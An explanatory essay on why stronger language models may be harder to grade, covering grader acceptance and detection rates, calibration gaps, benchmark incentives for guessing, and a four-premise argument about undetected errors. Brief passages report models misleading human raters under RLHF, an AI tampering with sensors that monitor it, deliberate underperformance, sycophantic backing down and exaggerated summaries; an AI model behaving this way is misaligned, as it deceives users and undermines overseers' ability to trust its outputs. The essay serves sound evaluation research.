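# Why more capable language models may become harder to evaluate

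## What it takes to grade a language model's answers

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that writes text in reply to text. To evaluate one, people give it questions, have a grader judge whether each answer is correct, and report the share judged correct. The grader can be a person, a computer program or another language model. Graders make mistakes, so it helps to distinguish the grader's verdict from the ground truth, which is whether the answer is actually correct.

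An example from June 2026 shows how the two can differ. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group of mathematicians gave ten unpublished research problems to four AI systems and recruited experts to referee the proofs. Problem 5 concerned an equation for a quantity that random noise constantly disturbs. The systems had to prove or disprove that the equation has at most one invariant measure, roughly a long-run statistical equilibrium. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly concluded that it does and gave what it called a complete proof.

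The proof was wrong because its decisive step applied a known result to every starting state of the system, when the result holds only for almost every one. "Almost every" is a technical term meaning that any exceptions together have probability zero. Such exceptions are harmless in many arguments, but they matter here because a second equilibrium, if one existed, could lie entirely among them, and the result would not rule it out.

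Whether this proof passes depends on the grader. A program that compared its final answer with a stored one would pass it, because the answer is right. A mathematician from another field might well pass it too. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues write that the error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate". Three specialists read the proof, and all recommended rejection. Another system's proof of the same problem, which reached the same answer, got the highest of four possible ratings from all three of its referees.

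### Four ways to grade

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers, so that different models can take the same test. The simplest rule is to compare each answer with a stored answer key. FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred expert-level mathematics problems, works this way. The answer to every problem is an integer or a symbolic expression, so a program can mark it (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026).

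Matching checks only whether the final answer is correct. A model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) lists purely numerical grading among the reasons why high reported accuracy can hide such faults. Matching can also reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues used a matching program to grade answers, then added a language model as a second grader to recover correct answers that the program had rejected.

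Evaluators usually grade computer code with a test program that runs the model's code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. This checks correctness only for those inputs, so a sorting routine that crashes only on an empty list will pass any test that doesn't include one. Still, there is a good case for using a program to grade answers where possible. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ranks grading by code as the fastest and most reliable method in its guide for developers.

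Much of what people want from a model can't be checked against an answer key or by running a test. People can judge these answers instead, but what their judgments measure depends heavily on what they are asked. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) describes Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer. The site gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month. These votes measure how appealing a reply is, and they track correctness only when the voter knows the subject or looks up the answer.

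For research-level proofs, having an expert check an answer line by line is the nearest thing to ground truth that most evaluations have, but the expert can still be wrong. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 US mathematical olympiad and had two experts mark 48 of the solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time.

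Some disagreements between graders come from different standards for a correct proof, even when the graders agree on the mathematics. Under the instructions to human judges in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a proof that omits one easy case loses one point out of seven, and a solution counts as correct from five points upwards. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) accepted only a full seven in two of its three datasets. The same proof is therefore correct under the first rule and incorrect under the second.

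Even people with ample resources can take time to judge an answer correctly. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company initially thought its proof of one problem from the first batch was likely correct, but concluded that it was incorrect after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

Because expert time is scarce, many evaluators now use a language model as the grader. Zheng and colleagues named this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. A model grader can compare two answers, score a single answer, or mark an answer against a reference solution. The team's experiments used GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, but the results show that judging appeal differs from judging correctness. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with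 each other. Yet in 20 trials on ten mathematics questions, it called an incorrect answer correct 14 times. With a reference answer, it did so 3 times. In one elementary example, GPT-4 accepted a wrong solution to a problem it could solve on its own.

Newer graders do this too, on much harder material. Naik and colleagues tested six models on proofs that human experts had already marked. In one case, the proof had an incomplete case analysis, and the grader supplied the missing justification itself and accepted the proof. They found this problem in all the models they examined. Charitable human readers do the same. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that its model grader often gave partial credit to proofs that depended entirely on a false claim, treating the false claim as a missing detail.

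Without an answer key or a reference answer, a person or a model can judge correctness only as far as they can follow and check the argument. Beyond that point, they can judge only by appearance, such as fluency, tone and the amount of detail. The amount of detail is a poor guide to correctness. The referees of the second First Proof batch repeatedly found that AI systems worked out the routine parts meticulously and glossed over the hardest steps, so a grader who checks a few steps and trusts the rest can miss the weak ones.

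### Counting the grader's mistakes

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, so its true accuracy, *b*, is 80%. Two graders then mark the same 100 answers.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 8 | 20 |
| Acceptance rate, *p* | 95% | 80% |
| Detection rate, *q* | 40% | 100% |
| Verdicts that agree with ground truth | 84 | 84 |
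| Score the grader reports | 88% | 64% |

The acceptance rate, usually called the true positive rate in papers, is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. The detection rate, or true negative rate, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Grader A accepts 12 of the 20 wrong answers. Grader B rejects all 20 but also rejects 16 correct answers. Both agree with the experts 84% of the time, so they would look equally good if that were the only figure reported.

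Agreement equals *bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*, so when most answers are correct, it depends mostly on the acceptance rate, *p*. For grader A, agreement is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84. A grader that accepted every answer unread would detect no errors, but it would agree with ground truth 80% of the time here, and 95% of the time for a model that is right 95% of the time. The grader bias, which is the reported score minus the true accuracy, is +8 points for grader A and −16 points for the other grader.

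A common repair is to report balanced accuracy, the plain average of the acceptance and detection rates. It separates the two graders in the table well enough, at 67.5% for A and 90% for B. But it is still an average, and a grader with rates of 90% and 60% gets the same figure whichever way round they fall. In the study by Naik and colleagues, balanced accuracy ran from 76.6% for the weakest grader to 87.7% for the best. The separate rates are more informative. On average, small open models wrongly rejected correct proofs about as often as the leading commercial models did, with a difference of 1.1 percentage points, but they let flawed proofs through 13.3 points more often. (Their paper counts a flawed proof that gets through as a "false negative", the reverse of the convention here.)

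A grader's correlation with human experts doesn't show which kinds of mistakes it makes most often. The automatic proof grader in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reached a correlation of 0.87, but its remaining faults included missing high-level logical errors and marking unconventional but correct solutions too harshly.

### Confidence and approval

Graders can also check the confidence, stated or implied, that usually comes with an answer. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. A weather forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about 80 of them, and overconfident if it rains on 50. Graders can apply the same test to a hundred answers that a model labels "80% sure".

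By that standard, a uniformly confident tone is a bad sign. Scientific American reported that when the First Proof team itself tested AI systems on the first batch of ten problems, the systems produced confident proofs for all of them, but only two were correct.

A well-calibrated model is not necessarily accurate. A model that assigns 50% confidence to every answer and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help users tell which answers are right. Users also form their own confidence in an answer as they read it, which may differ from the model's. Researchers call this difference the calibration gap.

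Developers use graders' judgements to train language models as well as to evaluate them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. In *Intelligence Testing*, an interview about their work at Anthropic, Bowman and Schiefer describe contractors who chat with an assistant that offers two responses, and who pick the one they prefer. Typically, developers train a second model on many such choices to predict which answer a person would favour, then train the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly. Anthropic also used choices of this kind to compare old models with new ones. In both training and evaluation, the choices record what raters liked, and a rater who does not notice an error may well reward it.

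### Hard, unreliable, or hard to evaluate

The difficulty of a task, the unreliability of a model and the difficulty of evaluating that model are separate things, though people often confuse them. A task is hard if few people or models can do it. A model is unreliable if its true accuracy is low. It is hard to evaluate if the available graders cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones with a reasonable amount of time and money, so that the acceptance rate or the detection rate is low. A model that deliberately performs below its ability also spoils an evaluation, but that is a different problem from graders missing unintentional errors.

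Answers are often easy to check even when the task is hard or the model is unreliable. Finding the prime factors of a very large number is hard, but checking a proposed answer only requires multiplying the factors together. A model that got every third long division wrong would be unreliable but easy to evaluate, because anyone with a calculator could catch each mistake.

The second First Proof batch gives more mixed examples. Problem 4, in metric geometry, was hard enough that no system made substantial progress, but all three referees spotted that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempt relied on a theorem that does not appear in the paper it cited. On Problem 6, in lattice theory, a system built at the University of California, Los Angeles, produced a proof that all three referees judged correct and complete, though one found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line". On Problem 8, the referees argued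 over whether to reject one proof or ask for major revisions. The proof depended on a claim that its citations did not support. The referees thought the claim was probably true but could not quickly prove it themselves.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar separation on a larger scale, with 15 models and more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often a pool of models solved it. On harder problems, model graders accepted a smaller share of correct answers, but their success at rejecting wrong answers was not consistently related to difficulty.

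A more reliable model can be harder to evaluate. For example, a model might get 30 of 100 answers wrong, and a grader might catch 27 of those errors. A far more reliable successor might get only 5 wrong, but with subtler errors, of which the grader catches one. The detection rate would then fall from 90% to 20%, and the grader would miss four wrong answers instead of three.

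## The gap between confidence and correctness in single answers

A reader who can't check an answer usually has to decide how far to trust it from the text alone. As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Those probabilities carry some information about whether the answer is right, but chatbots don't normally show them. The reader's confidence in an answer can therefore differ from the model's, and either can be too high or too low.

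*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compares a model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in them. In an illustration of the method, a model chooses a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and gives it a 46% probability of being correct, while a person who reads the model's explanation gives it 95%.

### Calibration gap, discrimination gap and calibration error

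Steyvers and colleagues measured both a calibration gap, the difference between readers' confidence and the model's, and a discrimination gap, the difference between how well readers and the model tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. The model's own calibration error is a separate measure, which is its confidence minus its accuracy and does not involve readers.

Suppose a model is 70% confident on average and right 60% of the time, while its readers are 85% confident in its answers. The model's calibration error is 10 points, and the calibration gap between the readers' confidence and the model's is 15 points. If the readers' confidence fell to 70%, the gap would close, but both they and the model would still be overconfident by 10 points.

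Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose 50 answers are held at 90% confidence and 50 at 60%. If 40 of the first group and 35 of the second are right, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, but confidence is 10 points too high in the first group and 10 points too low in the second. Steyvers and colleagues used expected calibration error, which prevents this cancellation. To calculate it, they grouped answers into bins by confidence and averaged the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size. They did this for both the model's confidence and the readers', and compared the results.

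The measure of discrimination was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly picked wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Terminology varies. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "calibration gap" for a model's average confidence minus its accuracy, which this report calls the model's own calibration error.

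### What readers could tell from an explanation

The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI and PaLM 2 from Google, all now very old models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that ranges from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. For multiple choice, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each letter from A to D. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true" as its confidence.

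They then recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States, most of whom they expected to have no expertise in the subjects. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. In the first experiment, 122 of these participants saw the explanations that the models produced by default.

| Model and questions | Model's accuracy | AUC, model's confidence | AUC, people's confidence |
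|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a grader that only accepts or rejects answers, AUC equals balanced accuracy, so an AUC of 0.59 means that the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected average 59%. People's calibration error was much larger than the model's in all three cases. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. The two multiple-choice models were also overconfident, but less so, while GPT-4o mini was somewhat underconfident on trivia.

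Part of the overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They covered the range of model confidence roughly evenly, so the sample had a larger share of low-confidence answers than ordinary use would. Someone with a fair idea of how often chatbots are right in general would therefore look overconfident here. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for the discrimination result, because AUC doesn't depend on the share of answers that are wrong.

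On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the model's. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. Self-rated expertise made little difference. With GPT-3.5, people who rated their expertise in a topic above 50% had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest, and the difference was not statistically convincing.

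In the second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations by prompting each model to write that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, at three different lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version, about nine words, gave only the answer and the expression of certainty. Across participants, every question appeared in all nine styles, regardless of the model's actual confidence in its answer.

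People's confidence rose with each step in the wording from "not sure" to "sure". It also rose with the length of the explanation. A hundred words of reasoning made people more confident in right and wrong answers alike, but didn't help them tell the two apart. Average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the statistical test favoured no difference between them.

To see what honest wording would do, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence, with "not sure" where it was low and "sure" where it was high. Both gaps narrowed for all three models. This was a simulation on existing data, so no participant used a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence throughout. The researchers also tuned the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence on the same data, although they report that the results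 were not very sensitive to the choice.

Even so, the study attributes much of the problem to how the model's explanations were written. The model's probabilities contained information that its default explanations left out. Including that information helped people judge the answers but did not help them answer better, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a right one. For such readers, the main benefit is knowing which answers to look up.

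Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses, neither of which they tested, about why a model's prose sounds more confident than its probabilities. One is that training on human preferences favours detailed, convincing explanations. The other is that once the model has written "The answer is A", each later word has to fit the text before it, and a confident case for A fits better than a doubtful one.

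### The cues that readers use

Length and tone are among the features that raise trust in an answer without tracking its correctness. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that the more conversational a chatbot is, the more likely users are to trust it, even when its information is "ridiculously wrong". They think a conversational reply weakens an assumption that normally protects people, that machines lack human intuition and judgement. Sundar also points to how closely such a reply fits the user's question, which makes it seem tailored (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

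Expressions of doubt are a more useful cue, and the wording experiments above show that people respond to them sensibly, so it is a problem when models delete them. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes a test in which ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude and LLaMA, summarised abstracts and articles from leading science journals. The researchers collected 4,900 summaries over a year. Six of the ten models systematically exaggerated what the original texts claimed, often through small changes of grammar. For example, "The treatment was effective in this study" became "The treatment is effective". A reader who hasn't seen the original can't tell that the summary has dropped a limit on the claim.

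Citations should be better evidence of correctness than tone because readers can check them, but they need to check whether the source supports the claim. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking, with web search on, made reference errors in only 6.4% of cases but had a 51.6% rate of content grounding errors, where the cited source does not support the claim. Another model's content grounding error rate fell from 83.9% to 29.5% with web search. A reader who checks only that a link leads to a real page on the right subject will therefore often be wrongly reassured.

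The same benchmark shows why a long conversation doesn't guard against errors. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from a first turn reappeared in later turns, because the model works from the whole conversation so far, including any mistakes. A reader could easily take this repetition for consistency.

### Why models guess

This matters mainly because models often don't say "I don't know" when they have no good answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

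Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even when every sentence in the training text is true. The proof turns any text-generating model into a classifier: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and invalid otherwise. Test the classifier on a mixture of half true statements and half random plausible falsehoods. Then, in the simplest version,

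error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ.

The last two terms are usually small. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, and δ measures a form of miscalibration that ordinary pretraining tends to remove. Without these terms, the claim is that a model will generate falsehoods at least about twice as often as it misclassifies them. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, misclassification is unavoidable for anyone missing from the training text. The number of facts that appear there only once can be used to estimate how many are missing. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the expected error rate on birthdays is at least 20%.

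The theorem applies to language models that are nearly calibrated, so it doesn't prove that hallucination is unavoidable. A program that answers only from a stored list and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else, never hallucinates, but it isn't a calibrated model of language. Developers can train a model away from calibration in the second stage of training, which leaves open why models still guess afterwards.

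Kalai and colleagues blame benchmark scoring for models' tendency to guess when they are unsure. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Abstaining is never the best choice under this rule, even if the chance is only 3%, so developers who select and train models for benchmark scores will favour models that guess.

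A penalty for errors changes this. If each wrong answer costs one point, the same 30% guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and abstaining is better. In general, with confidence *c* and a penalty of *k* points, answering pays when *c* − (1 − *c*)*k* is above zero, which means when *c* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). Kalai and colleagues start from the other end. They choose a confidence target *t* and set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*), so that answering pays exactly when confidence exceeds *t*. (For a target of 75% they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

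Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of a test's 100 questions and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The first abstains on those 40, while the second guesses and, on average, gets 12 right and 28 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 72 |
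| 1 | 50% | 60 | 44 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | −12 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 | −180 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model that is wrong 28 times ranks well above the one that is never wrong. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies from 1 to 10 and may still rank "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains a hallucination.

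Penalising wrong answers is an old idea that American tests such as the SAT once used. The proposal is newer in two ways. It would state the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can adjust how confident it must be before it answers. Without a stated penalty, there is no single right trade-off between answering more and erring less. It would also build penalties into the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test does little good if all the prominent leaderboards reward guessing.

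This argument concerns incentives and doesn't measure how much of today's guessing the marking causes. It also assumes that the grader recognises wrong answers, because a penalty can't discourage bluffs that the grader misses. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct answers but detects only 40% of wrong ones, and an answer gains one point if accepted and loses one if rejected. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then gains 0.41 points on average, whereas it would lose 0.4 with a grader that made no errors. Kalai and colleagues note a milder form of this problem in four of their ten benchmarks, where language models do the grading and may accept some incorrect bluffs.

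### How well calibrated newer models are

Another way to reward honesty is to ask for a probability with every answer and score the probability. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, released in 2025 and early 2026. They wrote 200 private four-choice questions in four categories: exact arithmetic, picturing a physical scene (such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it), recalling a particular word in a well-known book, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

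The answers were scored with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability that an answer is right and the outcome, counted as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a model gets its best expected score by stating its real chance of being right. For example, if an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 90% gives 0.57.

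Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard setting and 0.141 when set to reason less. Within each generation of every family, the larger model beat the smaller one. Newer models did not always beat older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models tested, came last by a wide margin at 0.367, behind models from Google's previous generation.

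ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare these numbers with 0.1875, the expected score for choosing at random and honestly stating 25%. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The comparison needs care, though, because the Brier score mixes calibration with how informative the probabilities are. A model that always says 50%, and is right half the time, scores 0.25 despite its perfect calibration. So a score somewhat above 0.1875 doesn't prove poor calibration. A score above 0.25 does, since no perfectly calibrated model can exceed it, and Flash-Lite is far beyond that line. Its errors came mostly from severe overconfidence on the physical scenes and the word questions. Claude Opus 4.6 erred in the other direction and was underconfident in all four categories.

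Other recent results also favour newer and stronger models, with some qualifications. *Certainty robustness* (2026) scored four models on whether they state higher confidence for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored clearly highest, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had moderately positive scores, and Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model with low accuracy, had a negative score. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models used as graders to decide whether a text was faithful to its source. The newest GPT, Claude and Gemini models gave verdicts that were more consistent with their stated confidence than those of earlier generations. This consistency helps anyone who wants to send a grader's doubtful verdicts to a human, but a consistent grader can still be wrong.

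All these figures come from prompts that ask models to state their confidence as a number. They don't show how sure a reader would be after an ordinary reply, which usually contains no such number. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure may not help much. *Certainty robustness* also tested what happens when a user challenges an answer, and found Claude Sonnet 4.5 extremely susceptible to flat contradiction, even though its stated confidence bore some relation to correctness. A user who sees the model back down learns little about whether its first answer was right.

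Better model calibration could widen the two gaps. If a new model separates its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.9, and readers of its fluent explanations stay near 0.59, the discrimination gap grows from roughly 0.16 to 0.31, although the readers are no worse off. Whether they benefit depends on how much of the model's uncertainty its explanations convey.

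## How the gap carries over from answers to evaluations

Reading a chatbot's answer and grading it for an evaluation are much the same task, since both involve deciding how likely the answer is to be right. If an evaluator used the readers from the earlier example as graders and reported their average confidence as the model's score, the score would be 85%, which is 25 points above the model's actual accuracy of 60%. The readers' calibration error on single answers would become the evaluation's grader bias. The same holds for graders who only accept or reject answers, since their confidence is in effect always 100% or 0%.

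The worry is that graders miss a larger share of errors as models get better. A bias of constant size would do limited harm, because it would leave the differences between models' scores unchanged.

### The argument in four premises

Premise 1: Graders infer whether an answer is correct partly from how it looks.

Premise 2: As models improve, the errors they still make show fewer signs of being errors.

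Premise 3: Graders do not improve fast enough to make up for this.

Premise 4: Nothing independent of the grader corrects the result.

Conclusion: A growing share of the remaining errors is missing from the reported score, and the grader cannot tell how large that share is.

A sign of error is anything in the text that a grader could notice, such as a contradiction or an invented citation. Some errors leave very few signs. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and models on chains of reasoning with three kinds of flaw, and omissions were the hardest for both to detect. To notice an omission, the reader has to know what should have been there, whereas a contradiction or a fabrication is present in the text.

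Selection is one reason to expect premise 2 to hold. Developers fix the errors that somebody notices, so the remaining errors are disproportionately ones that nobody noticed. This can happen without any intent on the model's part.

Together, the first three premises imply that the detection rate, *q*, falls. If graders improved in step with models, *q* would stay the same even as errors became subtler. The argument also needs premise 4, because an evaluator with access to ground truth could measure the fall in *q* and correct for it.

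### Earlier versions of the argument

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, made a much broader argument of this kind in *What failure looks like* (2019). He distinguished goals that are easy to measure from the goals people actually care about, which are harder to measure. For example, it is easier to persuade someone than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. He argued that machine learning widens this gap because it can search a huge number of strategies for the one that scores best on the measure. In his account, people can notice the problem and fix their measures for a while, but eventually this becomes too hard for human reasoning. He added that there might never be a clear moment when everyone recognised that things had gone wrong.

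Christiano had made the central claim even earlier, in a passage that Carl Shulman quoted in the discussion under the essay. He wrote that a world that looks appealing on a screen is not the same as a good one, and that the gap "will grow much larger over time".

Christiano was describing the direction of a whole society, including deliberate manipulation by companies and AI systems, whereas the four premises require only honest mistakes. He was also less gloomy than the essay's title suggests, and said in the discussion that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. One of his reasons bears on premise 3. He thought a system that tampered with the sensors people use to watch it would probably pass through intermediate stages, where a weaker AI could recognise hints of tampering. He expected this safeguard to stop working eventually, but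 quite late.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to single answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They describe a gap between what is correct and what looks correct to people, and argue that training for human approval can widen it. They also point out that human developers who spot-check a few outputs can be fooled in the same way. Their experiments are disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll rebuilt one of them with what they considered major bugs removed and did not find the effect (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*).

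Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) give a statistical version of the argument in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. They consider an evaluator who has only older, possibly weaker models to grade a newly released one. Their notation can be used to work out what the premises do and do not imply.

### From wrong verdicts to a wrong score

A grader accepts two kinds of answer: correct ones that it recognises and wrong ones that it misses. If a model's true accuracy is *b*, the correct answers that the grader accepts make up a share *bp* of the total, and the wrong answers that it accepts make up (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*). So

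reported score = *bp* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*).

Subtracting the true accuracy, *b*, gives

grader bias = (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) − (1 − *p*)*b*.

Errors that the grader misses raise the score, and correct answers that it rejects lower it. Here are three successive models, with invented numbers. The steep fall in the detection rate from A to B is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that graders detect far fewer of the errors that stronger models make.

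| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy, *b* | 60% | 80% | 98% |
| Acceptance rate, *p* | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Detection rate, *q* | 68% | 17% | 17% |
| Correct answers accepted, per 100 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 93.1 |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 100 | 12.8 | 16.6 | 1.7 |
| Reported score | 66.8% | 92.6% | 94.8% |
| Grader bias, in points | +6.8 | +12.6 | −3.2 |
| Verdicts that agree with ground truth | 81.2% | 79.4% | 93.4% |

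Model B gets one answer in five wrong but appears to fail only 7.4% of the time. Of the 7.4 answers rejected in every hundred, 4.0 are correct. A developer who studied B's recorded failures to find out what to fix would be looking mostly at correct answers, and would miss the 16.6 wrong answers in every hundred that were recorded as successes.

The comparison between B and C is worse, because the 18-point gap between them shrinks to about 2 points. C makes a tenth as many errors as B, which is a very large improvement for most purposes, but on a test of 500 questions, chance alone could easily produce a 2-point difference.

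Rearranging the first formula, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, shows where the other 16 points went:

reported score = (*p* + *q* − 1)*b* + (1 − *q*).

For a grader with fixed rates, this is a straight line with slope *p* + *q* − 1. The slope for B and C is 0.12, so each point of real improvement adds only 0.12 points to the score. This grader's scores can range only from 83% for a model that gets every question wrong to 95% for a perfect model.

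Between A and B, the score instead overstates the improvement. True accuracy rises by 20 points and the reported score by almost 26, because the grader becomes more lenient as the model improves. From B to C, accuracy rises nearly as much and errors fall by a much larger proportion, but someone who saw only the scores would see a large gain from A to B followed by a plateau.

The grader bias can become negative as models improve, as it does for C. When nearly all answers are correct, the grader has few errors to miss and many correct answers to reject by mistake. With these acceptance and detection rates, missed errors and mistaken rejections cancel out at a true accuracy of about 94%, and any better model gets a score that is too low. The argument is therefore about the share of errors that the grader misses, 1 − *q*, and does not imply that scores become ever more inflated.

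The agreement rate doesn't reveal the problem either. It is highest for C, at 93.4%, though the grader misses 83% of C's errors. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that if a grader agrees with ground truth on a share *r* of the answers, and *r* is at least as large as both the model's true accuracy and its error rate, the bias can be as large as 1 − *r* in either direction. With an agreement rate of 85%, one model's score could therefore be 15 points too high and another's 15 points too low. An evaluator who knew only the agreement rate could reliably rank only models whose true scores differ by more than 30 points. Leading models often differ by a few points or less, and ranking them reliably would require an agreement rate above 99%.

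### Harder to evaluate, but safer to rely on

C is still by far the safest of the three models for someone who acts on the accepted answers. Undetected errors per answer, (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*), are 12.8% for A, 16.6% for B and 1.7% for C. The grader misses as large a share of C's errors as of B's, but C makes far fewer errors.

Undetected errors increase from one model to the next only if the share of errors that the grader misses grows by a larger factor than the model's error rate shrinks. From A to B, the error rate halves, but the share missed grows by a factor of 2.6, from 32% to 83%, so undetected errors increase. A grader can't miss more errors than the model makes, so any model with an error rate below 12.8% leaves fewer undetected errors than A does, even if the grader accepts everything.

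This comparison assumes that people ask each model the same questions and that all errors are equally harmful. But people may well give a high-scoring model harder and more consequential work, and check that work less.

The selection effect behind premise 2 is fairly harmless by this measure. Of A's 40 errors in every 100 answers, the grader detects about 27 and misses about 13. If a successor corrected 20 of the detectable errors and changed nothing else, the grader would still miss about 13 of the remaining 20. The detection rate would fall from 68% to 36%, but the user would be no worse off. For undetected errors to rise to B's 16.6, the new model would have to make convincing errors where A was right or where A's error was easy to see. Experiments that report only a falling detection rate can't distinguish an increase in convincing errors from a decrease in detectable ones.

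The detection rate can also fall because checkers sensibly check less. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who reviews AI-written drafts and chooses how long to spend on each. Looking longer makes the worker more likely to find any error, with diminishing returns. In the paper's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to repair, while a missed error wastes 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only while the chance of an error is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. A worker who knows the AI's true error rate and checks for the best length of time will miss errors in about 0.85% of drafts, whatever the AI's error rate, as long as it is above that threshold.

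In Lijo's model, better drafts save time but don't reduce the number of errors that get through. The worker catches 98% of the errors when 40% of drafts contain one, but only 58% when 2% do, even though the errors are no subtler and the worker is no less skilled. The number of missed errors stays exactly the same because of Lijo's assumption about how detection improves with time, and it would not under other plausible assumptions.

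The result also assumes that the worker knows how often the AI is wrong. If they think it errs a tenth as often as it does, and still check at all, they let through ten times as many errors as they would if they knew the true rate. Similarly, if evaluators judge a model's error rate from a reported score that omits many errors, they have reason to check less carefully, and if they do, they will miss even more.

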